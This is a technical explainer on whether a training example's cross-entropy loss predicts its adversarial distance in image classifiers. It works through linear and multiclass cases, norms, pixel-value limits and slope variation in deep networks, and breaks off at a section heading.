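# Does an Example's Training Loss Predict Its Adversarial Robustness?

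## What are an example's loss and its adversarial distance, and why might they be related?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and a change to the input too small for a person to notice can switch a network's answer from the right class to a wrong one. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and a classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep its answer under such changes. Robustness varies from one input to the next. The same network may stop answering "dog" after a tiny change to one photograph but keep that answer after a much larger change to another.

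Finding the smallest change that makes the network misclassify a photograph takes a lot of computation. An example's loss measures how poorly the network's output fits the label, and training works to reduce it. It can be computed for every labelled example with very little work, so if examples with low loss reliably needed large changes, we could use the loss instead of the slower measurement.

### From logits to loss

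For an input $x$, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits. The predicted class $\hat y(x)$ is the class with the highest logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on an example with label $y$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of that label:

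$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} - f_y(x)$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird, and the logits for a photograph are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the label is "cat", the loss is $-\log 0.844 \approx 0.17$. The loss is never exactly zero, because finite logits always give the label a probability below one.

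The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the largest other logit, here $4 - 2 = 2$. For a correctly classified example the loss comes close to fixing this number. Exponentiating the loss and subtracting one leaves the summed exponentials of the other classes divided by the exponential of the labelled class, and therefore

$$-\log\left(e^{\ell} - 1\right) = f_y(x) - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{f_j(x)}$$

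The left-hand side is the margin implied by the loss. With two classes, the sum on the right has a single term, and the implied margin equals the logit margin. With more classes, every losing class adds to the sum, so the implied margin is smaller than the logit margin. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) prove in *MMA Training* that the gap is at most $\log(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. In the example, the implied margin is 1.69 and the logit margin is 2, so the gap is 0.31, within the bound of 0.69. With ten classes the bound is 2.2, and the gap reaches it when all nine losing classes have equal logits.

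### From input changes to distance

The adversarial distance of an example is the norm, or size, of the smallest input change $\delta$ that alters the model's prediction:

$$d(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\}$$

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, where they call the distance the "input margin" and list "robust radius" and "minimum distortion" as synonyms. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point on the boundary. The word "margin" on its own is best avoided because, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes, the literature uses it for gaps between outputs, distances in input space and distances inside the hidden layers.

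The size of $\delta$ depends on the norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input value. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard dataset of small photographs, each made of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, or about 0.03, gives a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.03 and $\ell_2$ size 1.74. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual limits for tests on this dataset as 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. The uniform shift exactly meets the $\ell_\infty$ limit but is more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. Changing a single colour value by 0.4 stays within the $\ell_2$ limit but is about thirteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A distance therefore means little without its norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning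 theory, also notes that neither norm perfectly models human perception.

Scionis and colleagues also require the perturbed image to stay within the valid range of colour values. This restriction can lengthen the distance but cannot shorten it.

Many robustness tests don't measure the distance, but check whether a change of a fixed size, called the budget, succeeds. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) calls these error-rate-based measures, in contrast to radius-based ones. A comparison with the loss needs the examples ranked by robustness, which distances allow, while a fixed budget gives only a yes or no for each example.

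### Why low loss might go with a large distance

The logit margin is zero on the decision boundary, so any input change that alters the prediction must reduce the margin to zero. A low loss means that the correct class starts with a large margin, which may take a large input change to eliminate. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) notes in passing that larger margins suggest more confident and more robust predictions.

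The intuition can be proved if the logit gap between the predicted class and any other class shrinks by at most $L$ per unit of input change, everywhere and in every direction. An example with logit margin $m$ then has an adversarial distance of at least $m/L$. In a two-class linear classifier, the gap changes at the same rate everywhere, so a correctly classified example's loss determines its adversarial distance exactly.

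In a deep network, the logit margin can fall at different rates around different examples. The loss depends only on the network's output at $x$, while the distance depends on how the output changes around $x$, so two examples with the same loss can have very different distances. For example, two photographs could have the same loss and a logit margin of 2. If the margin around one falls steadily by 1 per unit of change, the boundary is 2 units away. If the margin around the other stays flat for a tenth of a unit and then drops steeply, the boundary is barely more than 0.1 units away.

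Because $m/L$ is only a lower bound on the distance, it also doesn't guarantee that an example with a larger margin is farther from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues make this point about networks with a bounded rate of change. If $L = 10$, an example with margin 4 has a distance of at least 0.4, and exactly 0.4 if the margin falls at the maximum rate. An example with margin 2 has a distance of at least 0.2, but the distance might be 0.9 if the margin falls more slowly. The first example would then be closer to the boundary, despite its larger margin and normally lower loss.

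Measuring the slope at $x$ as well as the margin helps only partly. Ding and colleagues, reviewing defences that limit the rate of change, objected that a limit imposed only at the data points often fails to hold near them, and that a limit imposed everywhere tends to reduce accuracy. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures what the margin and slope miss. It splits each example's result under attack into the slack in the margin at the unperturbed input, the shortfall of a single attack step, and a "drift" term, which changes as an iterative attack takes more steps. The loss is related to the slack through the margin, but it doesn't measure drift.

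### Loss is not confidence

Confidence is the softmax probability of the *predicted* class, while the loss uses the probability of the *given* label. For a correctly classified example these are the same probability, so confidence equals $e^{-\ell}$. For a misclassified example they are the probabilities of different classes. Changing the label of the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 to "dog" raises its loss from 0.17 to 2.17. Its confidence stays at 0.844 and its adversarial distance is also unchanged, because neither depends on the given label.

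Definitions of the logit margin differ in the same way. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both start from the true class's logit, which makes the relabelled photograph's margin −2. Ngnawé and colleagues start from the predicted class's logit, which keeps the margin at +2. The definition given earlier also starts from the predicted class's logit, so that a logit margin, like an adversarial distance, is never negative.

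### Examples that are already wrong

Papers also differ in how they define a successful perturbation, and the definition determines how they treat misclassified examples. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the definitions by what they compare the perturbed example's prediction to.

| Definition | A perturbation succeeds when the new prediction differs from | Distance of an already misclassified example |
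|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the original prediction | positive |
| Corrupted instance | the true class of the original input | zero |
| Error region | the true class of the perturbed input | zero |

These definitions agree if the original prediction is correct and the perturbation is too small to change the input's true label. Otherwise, the error-region definition is hard to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, perturbed inputs usually have no labels of their own.

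Diochnos and colleagues study rules over strings of bits, and a small case can be checked by hand. Suppose an input has three bits, the true rule is "bits 1 and 2 are both on", and the learned rule is "bits 1 and 3 are both on". The learned rule is wrong on two of the eight possible inputs. Under the prediction-change definition, every input needs at least one bit flip, and the average is 1.25 flips. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the two misclassified inputs need no flips, so the average for the same learned rule falls to 1.00.

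Papers define adversarial distance using either the given label or the predicted class. Ding and colleagues use the given label, as do Scionis and colleagues, so a misclassified example has a distance of zero. Zhao uses both, defining an adversarial example by the true label and the robust radius by a change of prediction. *The Missing Margin* (2023), a study of corrupted training samples, measures distance from the predicted class, regardless of the label. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses a signed margin, which is negative for misclassified examples.

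Adversarial distance, as defined above, is the size of the smallest change to an example that alters the model's prediction, so even a misclassified example has a positive distance. For such an example, that change may well correct the prediction. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) states explicitly that the new prediction may or may not match the truth.

The convention for measuring a misclassified example's distance can shift the correlation considerably. A misclassified example always has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because its label cannot have more than half the probability. If its distance is defined as zero, every error combines a high loss with zero distance, which strengthens the correlation for a reason unrelated to perturbations. If distance is instead measured to a change in prediction, a confident error has a very high loss and may also have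 a long distance, which weakens the correlation. Errors are too common to ignore. Ngnawé and colleagues tested thirteen networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and the networks misclassified between 26% and 46% of the test images. A study can avoid the problem by keeping only correctly classified examples, or by replacing the loss with the predicted class's logit margin. Using the margin changes the question slightly, because a small logit margin indicates that an example is near the boundary but not which side of it is correct.

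### Training examples and held-out examples

The same formula gives the loss for examples the network trained on and for held-out examples, but only the loss on the former is a training loss. Training directly lowers that loss, and the loss on held-out examples usually ends up higher. Adversarial distances may not differ in this way. In experiments with standard training, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that the boundary did not appear to be closer to test images than to training images. If that holds for a given network, a training image and a test image at the same distance from the boundary can have quite different losses, and pooling the two sets would obscure any relation between loss and distance within each set.

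### What a cheap predictor would save

Computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks in general. Researchers instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a small successful perturbation over many gradient steps. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the true distance. Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's computation in forward and backward passes through the network. One of their attacks takes 500 steps, or 1,000 passes, per image. Their recommended combinations of attacks take 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image, and AutoAttack, the standard suite they compare against, takes up to 7,566 for a single budget. For 1,000 images, the largest combination takes 12 million passes, while computing the losses takes 1,000.

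Proving robustness also takes a lot of compute. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by averaging over noisy copies of the input, typically takes 2,000 forward passes per input. Their substitute needs one pass, but its guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input separately. The loss is limited as a proxy for robustness because it requires a label. It can sort a training set or a labelled test set, but for new inputs in deployment only label-free scores such as the logit margin are available.

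### One model at a time

Unless we explicitly compare models, "low loss" and "large distance" mean low and large relative to other examples in the same trained network. Losses from different networks are not on a common scale. For example, doubling every logit of a network doesn't change its decision boundary, and so doesn't change any adversarial distance, but it lowers the cat photograph's loss from 0.17 to 0.02. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* divides out this arbitrary scale before comparing separately trained classifiers. Within one network, all examples share the same scale, and doubling the logits doesn't change their order by logit margin.

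## What is the exact relation in a linear classifier?

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. The gap between two logits therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line in input space. This lets us calculate an example's adversarial distance from the weights, without running an attack, and compare it exactly with the loss. We first assume that input values can be any real numbers, because the minimum and maximum of pixel values complicate the formula.

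### Two classes

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. This difference is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the difference between the two weight vectors and $b$ is the difference between the two constants. The decision boundary is the hyperplane (a flat surface, or a line if there are only two input values) where this difference is zero. The logit margin is $m = |w \cdot x + b|$.

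A perturbation $\delta$ reaches the boundary if it changes $w \cdot x$ by $m$ in the right direction. By Hölder's inequality, $|w \cdot \delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_q \|\delta\|$, where $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of whichever norm measures $\delta$. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm as the largest value that $|w \cdot \delta|$ can take when $\delta$ has size at most 1. In other words, it is the fastest rate at which the margin can fall. A perturbation that uses this rate in full always exists, so

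$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

For the $\ell_2$ norm, the dual norm of $w$ is its ordinary length, and the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the hyperplane. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this perturbation as $-(w \cdot x + b)\,w / \|w\|_2^2$.

The two-class loss on a correctly classified example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the distance formula says that $m = \|w\|_q\, d$. Substituting one into the other, and then solving for $d$, gives

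$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-\|w\|_q d}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = \frac{-\log\left(e^{\ell} - 1\right)}{\|w\|_q}$$

The numerator on the right is the margin implied by the loss. With $\|w\|_q = 2$, three examples come out as follows.

| Distance | Logit margin | Loss | Natural log of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.313 | −1.16 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.049 | −3.02 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | −6.00 |

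Among correctly classified examples, a lower loss always means a larger distance, so their rank correlation is exactly −1. But the relation is far from linear. Increasing the distance from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the loss by 0.26, while increasing it from 1.5 to 3 lowers the loss by less than 0.05.

The logarithm of the loss is much closer to a linear function of distance than the loss itself is. When the margin is large, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is almost equal to $e^{-m}$, so the logarithm of the loss is almost equal to $-m$, which is $-\|w\|_q d$. In the table, the two differ by 0.16 in the first row, 0.02 in the second and about 0.001 in the third, which is roughly half the loss in each case. The slope of the logarithm against distance is $-0.72\,\|w\|_q$ at the boundary and approaches $-\|w\|_q$ far from it. With $\|w\|_q = 2$, each further unit of distance far from the boundary divides the loss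 by about $e^2$, or 7.4.

A single loss threshold also separates the examples that survive a fixed budget from those that don't. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses Hölder's inequality to show that the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ lowers a linear classifier's margin by $\varepsilon \|w\|_q$ on every example. If $\|w\|_q = 2$ and the budget is 0.5, every margin falls by 1, so the examples that survive are exactly those with a loss below 0.313.

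### What the weight norm does

The formula's one constant, $\|w\|_q$, can't be determined from the loss of a single example. A loss of 0.049 means a distance of 1.5 if the norm is 2, but 0.15 if the norm is 20. The norm usually changes during training. For example, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, cite proofs that it grows without limit in logistic regression on separable data.

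Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, call the weight norm a scaling parameter for the loss and show that it also changes the curve's shape. When the norm is very small, the loss is close to $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2\, d$ for a correctly classified example, so it is nearly linear in distance even without taking its logarithm. With a norm of 0.1, the distances in the table would give losses of 0.668, 0.621 and 0.554. When the norm is very large, the loss is close to zero for nearly all correctly classified examples and rises linearly with distance for misclassified ones.

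Tanay and Griffin give misclassified examples a negative distance, so distance always decreases as loss increases. The unsigned distance used here falls to zero at a loss of $\log 2$ and then rises. For a misclassified example, it is $d = \log(e^{\ell} - 1)/\|w\|_q$. When $\|w\|_q = 2$, an example 1.5 units from the boundary has a loss of 0.049 if it is on the correct side and 3.049 if it is on the wrong side.

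### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the boundary around a correctly classified example of class $y$ has several flat faces. For each rival class $j$, the gap $f_y(x) - f_j(x)$ is a linear function of the input with weights $w_y - w_j$, so the two-class formula gives the distance at which that rival catches up. The prediction changes as soon as any rival does, and therefore

$$d = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_q}$$

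In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' geometric description, the inputs that the model assigns to class $y$ form a polyhedron, and $d$ is the distance from $x$ to its nearest face. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a lower bound on the distance for any differentiable classifier and notes that the bound is exact when the classifier is linear.

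The loss combines the same gaps in a different way. Hein and Andriushchenko write it as

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(f_y(x) - f_j(x))}\Big)$$

The distance to the decision boundary depends on only one rival class, while the loss sums over all of them and doesn't include the weight norms. The loss therefore bounds both the logit margin and the distance but doesn't determine either.

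Write $\tilde m$ for the margin implied by the loss. By the bound that Ding and colleagues proved, the logit margin $m$ lies between $\tilde m$ and $\tilde m + \log(K-1)$. To turn the margin into a distance, let $a$ be the smallest and $A$ the largest of the norms $\|w_y - w_j\|_q$ over the rivals. Every rival trails by at least $m$ and has a norm of at most $A$, so the distance is at least $m/A$. The runner-up trails by exactly $m$ and has a norm of at least $a$, so the distance is at most $m/a$. Together these give

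$$\frac{\max(\tilde m,\, 0)}{A} \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \frac{\tilde m + \log(K-1)}{a}$$

The lower bound needs the zero because, with three or more classes, the model can classify an example correctly and still give the correct class less than half the probability. For example, if the correct class's logit is 0.1 higher than each of the other two, the loss is 1.03 and the implied margin is −0.59. The lower bound is positive when the loss is below $\log 2$.

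Suppose a model has ten classes and all its weight differences have norm 2. A loss of 0.049 then means a distance to the decision boundary between 1.5 and 2.6, and a loss of 0.0025 means a distance between 3 and 4.1. Both intervals are 1.1 wide, so the relative uncertainty is smaller for examples farther from the boundary.

Suppose all the weight differences have the same norm. Then, by the same bounds, the example with the lower loss is certain to be farther from the boundary if its implied margin is larger by more than $\log(K-1)$. For small losses, this means its loss is more than $K-1$ times smaller. In a ten-class model, an example with a loss of 0.001 is therefore farther away than one with a loss of 0.01, but an example with a loss of 0.002 is not guaranteed to be.

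### How the order can reverse

Suppose a linear classifier has three classes, the differences between their weight vectors all have norm 1, and it classifies two examples correctly. For example A, the correct class's logit is 4 higher than each of the other two. For example B, it is 3.5 higher than one and 10 higher than the other.

| Example | Leads over the two rivals | Loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
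| A | 4 and 4 | 0.036 | 4 |
| B | 3.5 and 10 | 0.030 | 3.5 |

B has the lower loss but is closer to the boundary. A's two rivals each add $e^{-4}$ to the sum inside the loss, so its loss is nearly double what it would be with one rival. The second rival doesn't change A's distance to the boundary, because a perturbation only has to make one rival's score equal the correct class's score. With three classes and equal norms, this kind of reversal can happen only if the two distances differ by less than $\log 2$ divided by the common norm, a bound of 0.69 here.

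The first reason examples scatter around the two-class curve is that they have different numbers of close rivals. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (Korbit and Zanon, 2026) defines a convenient measure of this number, though for studying a training algorithm rather than robustness. Let $\rho_j$ be rival $j$'s share of the total probability that the model gives to wrong classes. The effective number of competitors is $1/\sum_j \rho_j^2$, which is about $k$ if $k$ rivals split that probability evenly and the others get almost none.

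The gap between the logit margin and the implied margin is $-\log$ of the largest share, and it never exceeds the log of the effective number. The gap could reach 6.9 in a thousand-class model, but if only two rivals are close, it is about 0.7, as in a three-class model.

The other cause of scatter is that the weight differences usually have unequal norms. If a perturbation can close the gap to rival 1 at a rate of 1 per unit of distance and the gap to rival 2 at a rate of 3, an example with gaps of 8 and 4 has a loss of 0.018 and a distance of $4/3$, or 1.33, because the gap to rival 2 closes first. An example with gaps of 2 and 8 has a loss of 0.127, about seven times higher, but its distance is 2. Each example has only one close rival, so the number of close rivals does not explain this mismatch.

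Unequal norms can distort the ranking more than close rivals can. Close rivals shift the distance by a limited amount. Unequal norms multiply it, so their effect does not fade as margins grow. Suppose the largest norm in the ten-class model is 1.5 times the smallest. An example is then guaranteed to be farther from the decision boundary than one with a loss of 0.049 only if its loss is nearly 120 times smaller, compared with about nine times smaller when the norms are equal.

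Replacing the loss with the logit margin removes the scatter from close rivals but not the scatter from unequal norms. Ngnawé and colleagues encounter the same issue in the last layer of a deep network, which is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. They point out that the logit margin is proportional to the distance in that feature space if all the weight differences have the same norm. In a fully linear model, the norms are the same for every example, so we can calculate them once and then convert each example's logits into its exact distance with $K-1$ divisions.

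### Changing the norm

The formula covers every $\ell_p$ norm with $p \geq 1$. The dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so $\ell_2$ is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. An appendix to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) takes the shortest perturbation for each norm from a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis.

Suppose a two-class model has weights $w = (3, 4)$ and an example has a logit margin of 14. The perturbation has to lower $w \cdot x$ by 14, and the smallest one that does so depends on how we measure size.

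| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of $w$ | Distance | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | 2 | (−2, −2) |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 2.8 | (−1.68, −2.24) |
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | 3.5 | (0, −3.5) |

The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary moves every input value by the same amount under $\ell_\infty$, but only the most heavily weighted value under $\ell_1$. In a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 equally large weights, the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is 55 times their $\ell_2$ norm, so each image's $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is 1/55 of its $\ell_2$ distance. If only one weight were nonzero, the two distances would be equal.

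With two classes, changing the norm multiplies all distances to the decision boundary by the same constant, so their order stays the same. With more classes, each rival class has its own conversion factor, the ratio of the dual norm to the $\ell_2$ norm of the weight difference. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses these factors when it extends its bounds from two classes to many.

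The factors can change which rival is nearest, and therefore the order of the examples. For example, if a model has four input values and the weight difference is (2, 0, 0, 0) for rival 1 and (1, 1, 1, 1) for rival 2, both differences have an $\ell_2$ norm of 2, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 2 and 4.

| Leads over rivals 1 and 2 | Loss | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
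| 3 and 4 | 0.066 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 and 10 | 0.079 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The upper example is farther from the boundary in $\ell_2$ but nearer in $\ell_\infty$. Its loss doesn't depend on the norm, so ranking by loss gets the order right for one norm and wrong for the other.

### Limits on pixel values

If the perturbed image must keep its pixel values between 0 and 1, the closed form is only a lower bound on the distance.

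Hein and Andriushchenko show how to calculate the exact distance with these limits for the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. For $\ell_\infty$, the calculation moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that lowers the margin, stops each pixel when it reaches 0 or 1, and continues with the others until the margin is zero. For $\ell_2$, it moves the pixels in proportion to their weights, stopping each at the same limits. For $\ell_1$, it moves the most heavily weighted pixel as far as needed or allowed, then the next. The distance is the smallest result across all rival classes. Sorting the pixels takes most of the time, so the calculation remains fast for large images.

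The limits introduce scatter even with two classes. Let $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -2.1$, and measure distance in $\ell_\infty$.

| Pixel values | Loss | Distance without limits | Distance with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.313 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.313 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| (0.5, 0.45) | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

The first two images have the same loss but different distances to the boundary. In the first image, the second pixel can only fall by 0.1, so the first pixel has to change more. The third image has a lower loss than the first but is closer to the boundary, which cannot happen in a two-class linear model without limits on pixel values.

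The effect is easiest to see when many pixels are at 0 or 1, as in pictures of handwritten digits on a black background. A pixel at its limit that would need to move past it can't contribute to the perturbation. If no other pixel reaches a limit, the original formula still works once we drop the blocked pixels' weights from $w$, so the weight norm depends on the image. If all the weights have the same magnitude and half of the pixels are blocked, the $\ell_\infty$ distance doubles and the $\ell_2$ distance grows by 41%, while the loss stays the same.

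Calculating the unrestricted perturbation and then clipping whatever falls outside the range gives the wrong answer. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, clips its perturbations this way. For the first image in the table, clipping would leave a margin of 0.17, so the prediction wouldn't change.

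Sometimes no valid image is on the other side of the boundary. If $b$ were 0.5 in the example, $3x_1 + 4x_2 + 0.5$ would be positive for every valid image. Croce and Hein detect such cases by setting each pixel to whichever limit gives the lower margin and checking whether the margin is still positive.

These limits also matter for a recent use of the closed form. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies a model that scores each bird photograph on 312 attributes, such as "has curved beak", then uses a linear layer to choose among 15 species. Sridhar applies the formula to the linear layer, so the distance is in attribute scores, not pixels, and adds a training penalty that favors larger distances. The paper reports that the penalty raises the $\ell_2$ norm of the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to more than 4,200, with accuracy within 2.2% of the original.

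The larger number cannot be a distance to the decision boundary. Every attribute score lies between 0 and 1, so any two valid sets of scores are at most $\sqrt{312}$, or 17.7, apart. If the linear layer assigns even two valid sets of scores to different species, then every valid set is within 17.7 of one that receives a different prediction. A layer with distances in the thousands would have to predict the same species for every bird, which would make its accuracy very low. The number may be so large because Sridhar's main algorithm looks for a perturbation that brings all the other species almost level with the target species at once, which can be much longer than the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction.

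## What loosens the relation in deep networks?

In a two-class linear classifier, ranking examples by loss also ranks them by distance to the decision boundary, because the maximum rate at which the logit margin can fall is the same around every example. In a deep network, that rate differs between examples, so an example with a lower loss can be closer to the boundary than one with a higher loss.

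### The first-order estimate

Close to an example $x$, a network behaves approximately like a linear function with the same value and gradient. Let $m(x)$ be the logit margin and let $s(x)$ be the local slope, which is the dual norm of the margin's gradient with respect to the input. If the slope stayed constant all the way to the decision boundary, the linear formula would apply, which suggests the estimate

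$$d(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{s(x)}$$

Two examples with a margin of 3 both have a two-class loss of 0.049, but if their slopes are 2 and 6, their estimated distances are 1.5 and 0.5. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own gap and slope, and the estimated distance is the smallest ratio of gap to slope.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, give a condition under which this works for the $\ell_2$ norm. Within a radius of about $m/s$, the gradient must change by much less than its own length. Suppose it changes by at most a fraction $\rho \leq 1/2$ of its length anywhere within twice the estimated distance. Their error bound then implies

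$$\frac{m}{s(1+\rho)} \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \frac{m}{s(1-\rho)}$$

If $\rho = 0.1$, the true distance is within about 11% of the estimate. If $\rho = 0.5$, it could be anywhere from two thirds to twice the estimate.

### A residual unit with two slopes

Residual networks consist of units that add a correction to their own input. The correction usually involves a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A one-dimensional example is

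$$g(x) = x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For positive $x$ the correction is zero, so $g(x) = x$. For negative $x$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = -x$, so $g(x) = 4x$. If $g$ is the difference between the logits of two classes, the decision boundary is at zero. Here are two correctly classified examples:

| $x$ | Logit margin | Local slope | Loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.127 | 2 |
| −1 | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 1 |

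The example at −1 has about a seventh of the other's loss but is half as far from the boundary. The first-order estimate is exact for both, so unequal slopes alone cause the reversal.

Ranking by loss still gives the right order for two examples on the same side of zero. It gets a pair wrong only when the examples are on opposite sides and the positive one is between one and four times as far from the boundary as the negative one. If the examples are spread evenly from −1 to 1, this happens in 3/8 of the pairs on opposite sides, and the Kendall correlation between loss and distance is −0.625 instead of −1.

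The first-order estimate itself fails if the slope changes between the example and the boundary, and no measurement at the example can detect that change. Suppose we add 2 to $g$, which moves the boundary to $x = -0.5$. The example at $x = 2$ then has a margin of 4 and a slope of 1, so its estimated distance is 4. Its actual distance is only 2.5, because the slope is 4 below $x = 0$.

### How much unequal slopes weaken the correlation

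Taking logarithms of the first-order estimate gives

$$\log d \approx \log m - \log s$$

Let $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of $\log m$ and $\log s$ across examples. If margins and slopes are independent, the covariance of $\log m$ and $\log d$ is $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of $\log d$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2$. The correlation between $\log m$ and $\log d$ is therefore

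$$\frac{\sigma_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

A spread of 0.8 means that margins typically differ from their middle value by a factor of about 2.2, and a spread of 0.3 means that slopes typically differ from theirs by a factor of 1.35. With these spreads, the correlation is 0.94. If both spreads are 0.8, it falls to 0.71. If the logarithms follow bell curves, the corresponding Kendall correlations are 0.77 and 0.50. In a two-class model, ranking correctly classified examples by loss instead of margin gives the same Kendall correlations with a minus sign.

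Margins and slopes may not be independent, however. If the correlation between their logarithms is $r$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_m - r\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2r\sigma_m\sigma_s}}$$

| Spread of margins | Spread of slopes | Correlation of margin and slope | Correlation of margin and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
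| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

When margin and slope rise together, the steeper slope cancels some or all of the benefit of the larger margin. In the last row, slopes grow more than proportionally with margins, so examples with larger margins tend to be closer to the boundary. But slopes can rise with margins without changing how examples rank. If every slope were exactly proportional to the square root of the margin, distances would be too, and ranking examples by distance would give the same order as ranking them by margin.

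There is a structural reason to expect margin and slope to rise together. Bartlett and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that each layer adds) satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. The same is true of the logit margin, so in the $\ell_2$ norm

$$m = s\,\|x\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the margin's gradient. Dividing by $s$ gives an estimated distance of $\|x\|\cos\theta$, which doesn't depend on the slope at all. Suppose two images have the same length and angle, but one has three times the slope. It then has three times the margin and a lower loss, with no increase in estimated distance. Bias terms break the identity, so in most practical networks this is only a tendency.

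*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* gives a rough indication of how much slopes vary in practice. It scores CIFAR-10 training images by altering each one, for example by flipping or cropping, and dividing the change in the logits by the change in the image. At one point in training, the median score was 0.223, the 90th percentile 0.417 and the 99th percentile 0.662. These percentiles fit a bell curve in the logarithm of the score, with a spread of about 0.5. If slopes had that spread and were independent of margins with a spread of 0.8, the correlation would be 0.85. But the score is only a crude stand-in for the local slope, since a flip is a large change and doesn't follow the steepest direction.

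### Slopes that change on the way to the boundary

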